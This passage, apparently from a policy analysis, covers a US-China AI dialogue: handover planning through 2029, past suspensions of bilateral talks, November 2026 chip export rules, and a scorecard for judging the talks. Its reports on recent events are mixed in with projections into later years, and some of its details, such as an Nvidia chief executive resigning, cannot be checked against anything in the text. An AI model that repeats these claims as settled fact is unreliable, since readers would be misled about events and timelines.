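| 20 January 2029 | New US president | Duty desks send their normal daily test |
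| March 2029 | Many US posts still empty | Career deputies meet by video |
| By 30 June 2029 | New US team in place | The new leads decide whether to keep, rename or end the senior dialogue |
| 30 June 2030 | Text expires | The governments renew the working group or let it end |

The September 2027 text is the most important step and the easiest to postpone. Before the party congress, He Lifeng has the authority to approve it, and Bessent can present it to Trump as a practical result. The text should name offices and list people's names in an annex that either side can update by letter. The US Congress should receive a copy.

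American law already requires departments to plan who will temporarily fill political posts and to choose a senior career official to oversee the transition. The 2028 handover files should be short enough for a busy newcomer to read. The AI file could contain the text, the contact list, the last four meeting reports and one page of open requests. It should also record what the Chinese side did not answer, because a new team will distrust a file that contains only good news.

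Officials should not sign a large AI agreement in December 2028 unless the incoming team supports it, though they will be tempted to finish one while the people who know each other are still in office. A new promise on AI made in the last weeks of one presidency would be an easy target for the next president. The 2024 renewal of the science agreement was safe to complete late because it continued something that already existed.

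If the new president wants to stop the talks anyway, officials should try to save the contact list and duty desks first. They cost little, do not require a meeting with a Chinese leader, and would be the hardest parts to rebuild during an emergency.

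## Judging whether the talks work

A dialogue can fail while the governments that created it are still in office. Talks that depend on the rest of the US-China relationship have broken down in four main ways, and people outside the delegations can look for signs of each.

### Suspension as punishment

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. In response, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced three days later that China was cancelling three military channels and suspending five civilian ones, including climate talks and cooperation on drug control, which had nothing to do with Taiwan. Foreign minister Wang Yi had warned the Americans a year earlier that climate cooperation was an oasis, and that the desert around it would sooner or later swallow it.

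| What China stopped | Earliest clear sign of its return | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024, in Washington | 17 months |
| Drug cooperation | January 2024, first working group meeting | 18 months |
| Work on cross-border crime; legal assistance in criminal cases | February 2024, ministers' meeting in Vienna | 18 months |
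| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024, in Hawaii | 20 months |
| Return of illegal immigrants | June 2024, a large charter flight | 23 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024, by video | 25 months |

The fourth row is the least certain, because a ministers' meeting doesn't prove that prosecutors were exchanging evidence again.

The United States made its most visible concession to get China's cooperation on drugs. China wanted a Chinese police forensic institute removed from the American trade blacklist, where the Commerce Department had placed it in 2020 over abuses against Uyghurs. The department removed it in November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. China also demanded that Washington lift its sanctions on the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, before he and his American counterpart could meet. Washington refused, and the demand lapsed when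 China dismissed Li in October 2023. The climate talks resumed without any known concession.

China kept some talks going. On 26 August 2022, three weeks after the announcement, Chinese and American regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without it, about 200 companies risked losing their listings. Beijing seems to have kept the talks it needed and stopped those it thought mattered more to Washington. An AI channel would therefore be less likely to be stopped if it gave Chinese officials something they would miss, such as early warning of flaws in software that Chinese companies use.

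This kind of failure is usually easy to spot, because a government that wants to punish another wants people to notice. It is harder to see from outside when a government does it more quietly, by not answering proposed dates or by sending a junior official in place of the expected chair.

### Talks as a bargaining chip

A government can also offer or withhold talks to win a concession on another subject. The other government may then shelve a measure it favors so that the talks continue. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 are a useful test of whether this has happened with the AI Dialogue.

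The US Commerce Department issued the restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to sell large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington suspects are routes to China. The restrictions have some gaps, such as still allowing Chinese companies to rent computing power inside the United States (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

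The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Bessent's department therefore helped write the restrictions while he was the American lead for the AI Dialogue.

China's Foreign Ministry replied that the rule broke the consensus between the two sides. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. China could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States end as scheduled on 27 November.

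The timing has several possible explanations. The Korea Times notes that Trump often makes technology threats before meetings with Xi, so the rule may have been a form of pressure. But the Commerce Department was also facing criticism at home for failing to stop chip smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before over a relationship with an executive at a Singapore cloud company. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) adds that the administration was divided over chip sales.

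The presidents met despite the dispute. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more communication on AI risks, and Bessent said afterwards that their understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Neither government publicly threatened to end the AI Dialogue. However, Stan had reported that the two governments were also expected to hold an AI safety dialogue, and neither has confirmed that it took place, so it is unclear whether the AI talks themselves continued through the dispute.

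An observer can also watch what the United States offers. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November. Offering more H200s would probably gain Washington little. Rented computing power is worth more to Chinese developers, and the new rule lets Washington ration it. If Washington issued a burst of licences for overseas data centres just after an AI meeting, an observer would have reason to suspect a deal.

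### Meetings that produce only meetings

So far, the AI talks of 2026 have mainly led to promises of more talks. The critical view in Stan was that the presidents' discussion in May had produced no signed agreement, so nobody should expect much from the next one.

The September summit's results on AI fell short of high expectations. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the summit that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, but each government's list of results contained only three sentences on AI.

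It is normal for early meetings to produce few results. Officials usually have to use the first meeting to arrange a second, and the US-EU technology council concentrated on results only at its third. By their third meeting, though, US and Chinese officials should have produced something that people outside the room can use, such as a definition, a contact list or a report on a test.

Long lists of results can hide the problem. In 2016 the foreign policy half of the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue listed more than 100 results, many of them promises to keep discussing a subject. An observer can shorten such a list by crossing out every item that:

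- announces a meeting or a new forum
- repeats an earlier promise
- has no office responsible for carrying it out

The September texts on AI do badly on this exercise because all three of their sentences would be cut. One creates the dialogue, and another announces its next exchange. The third, on the incident channel, promises something new but names no office. It would be restored once each government named a duty desk.

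Incident reports would be one useful product of the talks. The state broadcaster's account 玉渊谭天 argued in October that without them, the two sides would have no file of cases from which to learn how the risks change. The number of incidents the two delegations have studied together would be a good measure of progress, and they could publish that number without revealing details.

### When only one side learns

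In the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, which both countries wanted to keep from thieves. In July 1998, the scientists demonstrated equipment for this together in Beijing.

The following May, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. It also thought that China had learned from its extensive contacts with American laboratory scientists. The exchange between the laboratories stopped. Specialists at Stanford disputed much of the report that year. The American scientists had also gained a rare look at Chinese nuclear facilities, but much of the evidence was secret, so it was hard to settle in public which side had learned more. The two countries later resumed work on nuclear security through civilian agencies and opened a joint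 training centre in Beijing in 2016.

AI testers could face the same accusation. They could answer it better if each delegation recorded the questions it asked and the answers it gave. Suppose each side asks 12 questions over three meetings, and the Americans answer nine while the Chinese answer three. That gap would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that the exchange was unfair. The Americans may have asked harder questions, and one honest account of a failed sandbox can be worth more than nine answers about published methods. The record should mark which answers were already public.

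Outsiders would not see the questions, but legislators could ask for the totals. If one side had given almost nothing new after a year, the other could narrow the agenda or end the talks.

### The case against talking

Opponents in Washington can object to the talks even if Chinese officials are sincere. Chinese models are catching up with American ones, partly through access to American chips. A president who wants the next meeting with Xi to go well has a reason to postpone export controls, and each month of delay gives Chinese developers more computing power. In return the United States gets promises that it cannot check. The public hears that the two leaders are managing the danger, so companies face less pressure at home. The United States also cannot take back the computing power if China later breaks its word, as American officials say it did after the 2015 commitment on commercial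 hacking.

The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace the Biden administration's rule on global chip sales, but did not do so until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times.

The AI talks can't have caused most of that delay, because the presidents didn't agree to hold them until May 2026, more than a year after the delay began. The trade truce and the divisions inside the administration are more likely causes. Washington also issued the rule while the next AI exchange was still pending. The objection therefore applies much more to the truce than to the AI Dialogue. But keeping the dialogue in the trade channel gives a hesitant president one more thing he could lose by acting.

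Some descriptions of the talks, such as the "minimum guardrails" headline in BigGo Finance, appear to offer false reassurance. It is less clear that such claims have weakened safety rules at home, since Trump openly opposes global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Both governments complain about broken promises. American officials say rare-earth magnets are arriving too slowly, according to Stan. A Chinese spokesperson said the new chip rule ran counter to "common understandings", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported. This history is a good reason not to rely on promises that neither side can check, such as promises about how a military uses AI. It is a weaker argument against exchanging telephone numbers or studying a published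 incident, because each side benefits at once and doesn't have to trust the other to deliver later.

### The case for talking

Chow reported in July 2026 that former senior American officials have argued AI talks would serve US national security even if the two sides held them just for the sake of dialogue. At an Asia Society event that month, Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, valued the talks for "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. In this view, a meeting can be worthwhile even if the Chinese delegation agrees to nothing, because American officials learn more about what worries it.

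The 2024 Geneva talks modestly support this argument. The Americans learned that the Chinese delegation didn't take runaway AI very seriously and cared much more about export controls. That was useful to know, though an attentive reader of Chinese policy statements might have guessed the second part.

American officials can use talks to learn what a Chinese ministry would do if a model escaped, who would make that decision and which questions Chinese officials refuse to answer. Talks are a poor way to learn about Chinese models, since anyone can download many of them. Outsiders can't measure how much American officials have learned from the talks, because the officials rarely publish it. Former diplomats may also be inclined to value the kind of work they used to do.

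Chu's argument also has a drawback, because a Chinese official who reads her remark about exploiting China's vulnerabilities has good reason to say less at the next meeting and to suspect that questions about safety are a form of intelligence gathering. Supporters would do better to emphasise knowledge that makes both countries safer, such as how a laboratory contains a model during a test.

Supporters also argue that officials need to know each other before an emergency. This is plausible, and the bank regulators' contact list was a sensible way to act on it. But China left American military calls unanswered in 2022 and 2023, even though the two militaries had a working line and had been meeting for years. Familiarity helps when both governments want to talk but may do little otherwise.

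Much of the disagreement is about what the United States must give up for the talks. If they take only travel money and staff time, they don't have to achieve much to be worth holding. They would have to achieve a great deal if they required the United States to postpone export controls for six months, and nothing the two governments have published so far would justify that delay.

### A scorecard

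Six signs would show whether a dialogue is working. They are deliberately hard to meet with an announcement.

1. **A named contact on each side.** Each government has named an office below the leads that must answer messages.
2. **A dated next meeting.** The two sides have set a day, and "by November" doesn't count.
3. **Technical staff present.** People who test or regulate AI systems attend and speak.
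4. **A tested line.** Duty officers have exchanged practice messages, including at least one outside office hours.
5. **A written output.** The talks have produced a text that tells somebody what to do.
6. **Survival of one serious dispute.** A scheduled meeting has gone ahead while the governments were fighting over something else.

The table applies them to three dialogues. The first two show what a weak and a strong result look like.

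| Sign | AI talks in Geneva, 2024 | Financial working group, end of 2024 | AI Dialogue, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contact | Partly: delegation heads only | Yes: lists of contacts | Partly: Bessent and He Lifeng, but no office |
| Dated next meeting | No | Partly: regular meetings, no published calendar | Unknown: November deadline passed, no later date published |
| Technical staff | Partly: mainly on the American side | Yes: financial regulators | Unknown |
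| Tested line | No | Unknown | Unknown: no public sign of a working line |
| Written output | No | Yes: contact letters | Partly: three sentences in each government's list |
| Survived a dispute | No | Yes: two rounds of chip controls | Unknown: depends on the November exchange |

If a "yes" earns one point and a "partly" earns half, the Geneva talks score 1 out of 6. The financial group scores between 4.5 and 5.5, depending on whether anyone tested its contact list. The AI Dialogue scores 1 if every unknown answer is "no" and 5 if every one is "yes", which is too wide a range to call it a success or a failure. Either government could remove much of the uncertainty by saying whether the November exchange took place and who attended.

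The Shenzhen summit showed that the presidents would meet despite the chip rule, but not that specialists would, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the AI Dialogue can survive a dispute. The strain may continue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who named the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the détente, so the dialogue will probably have other chances to show that it can keep meeting through a dispute.

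The scorecard has weaknesses. Officials who know about it could raise their score by holding a ten-minute video call to keep a scheduled date, or by sending one test message and never another. How much each of the six signs matters also depends on the task. An incident channel without a tested line is of very little use even if it scores well on the other signs, while a group that compares testing methods can manage without one. And a high score doesn't protect a dialogue from a change of president, since the financial group apparently stopped meeting within weeks of earning one.

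Some of the missing information may be secret for good reasons; governments don't normally publish duty officers' telephone numbers, for example. But they could confirm that both desks exist, give the date of the last test and say how many technical staff attended the last meeting. Members of Congress could ask Bessent for these facts in a closed session. Journalists could ask the Chinese Foreign Ministry, though it might again refer them to an unnamed department.

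June 2027 would be a fair date to judge the AI Dialogue firmly. It will have had nine months since the Washington summit, and no handover will yet have interrupted it. If it has four clear "yes" marks by then, including technical staff and a tested line, it would deserve more staff and harder questions. If it still has neither technical staff nor a tested line, observers should treat it as a subject for summit statements and stop counting on it in an emergency.
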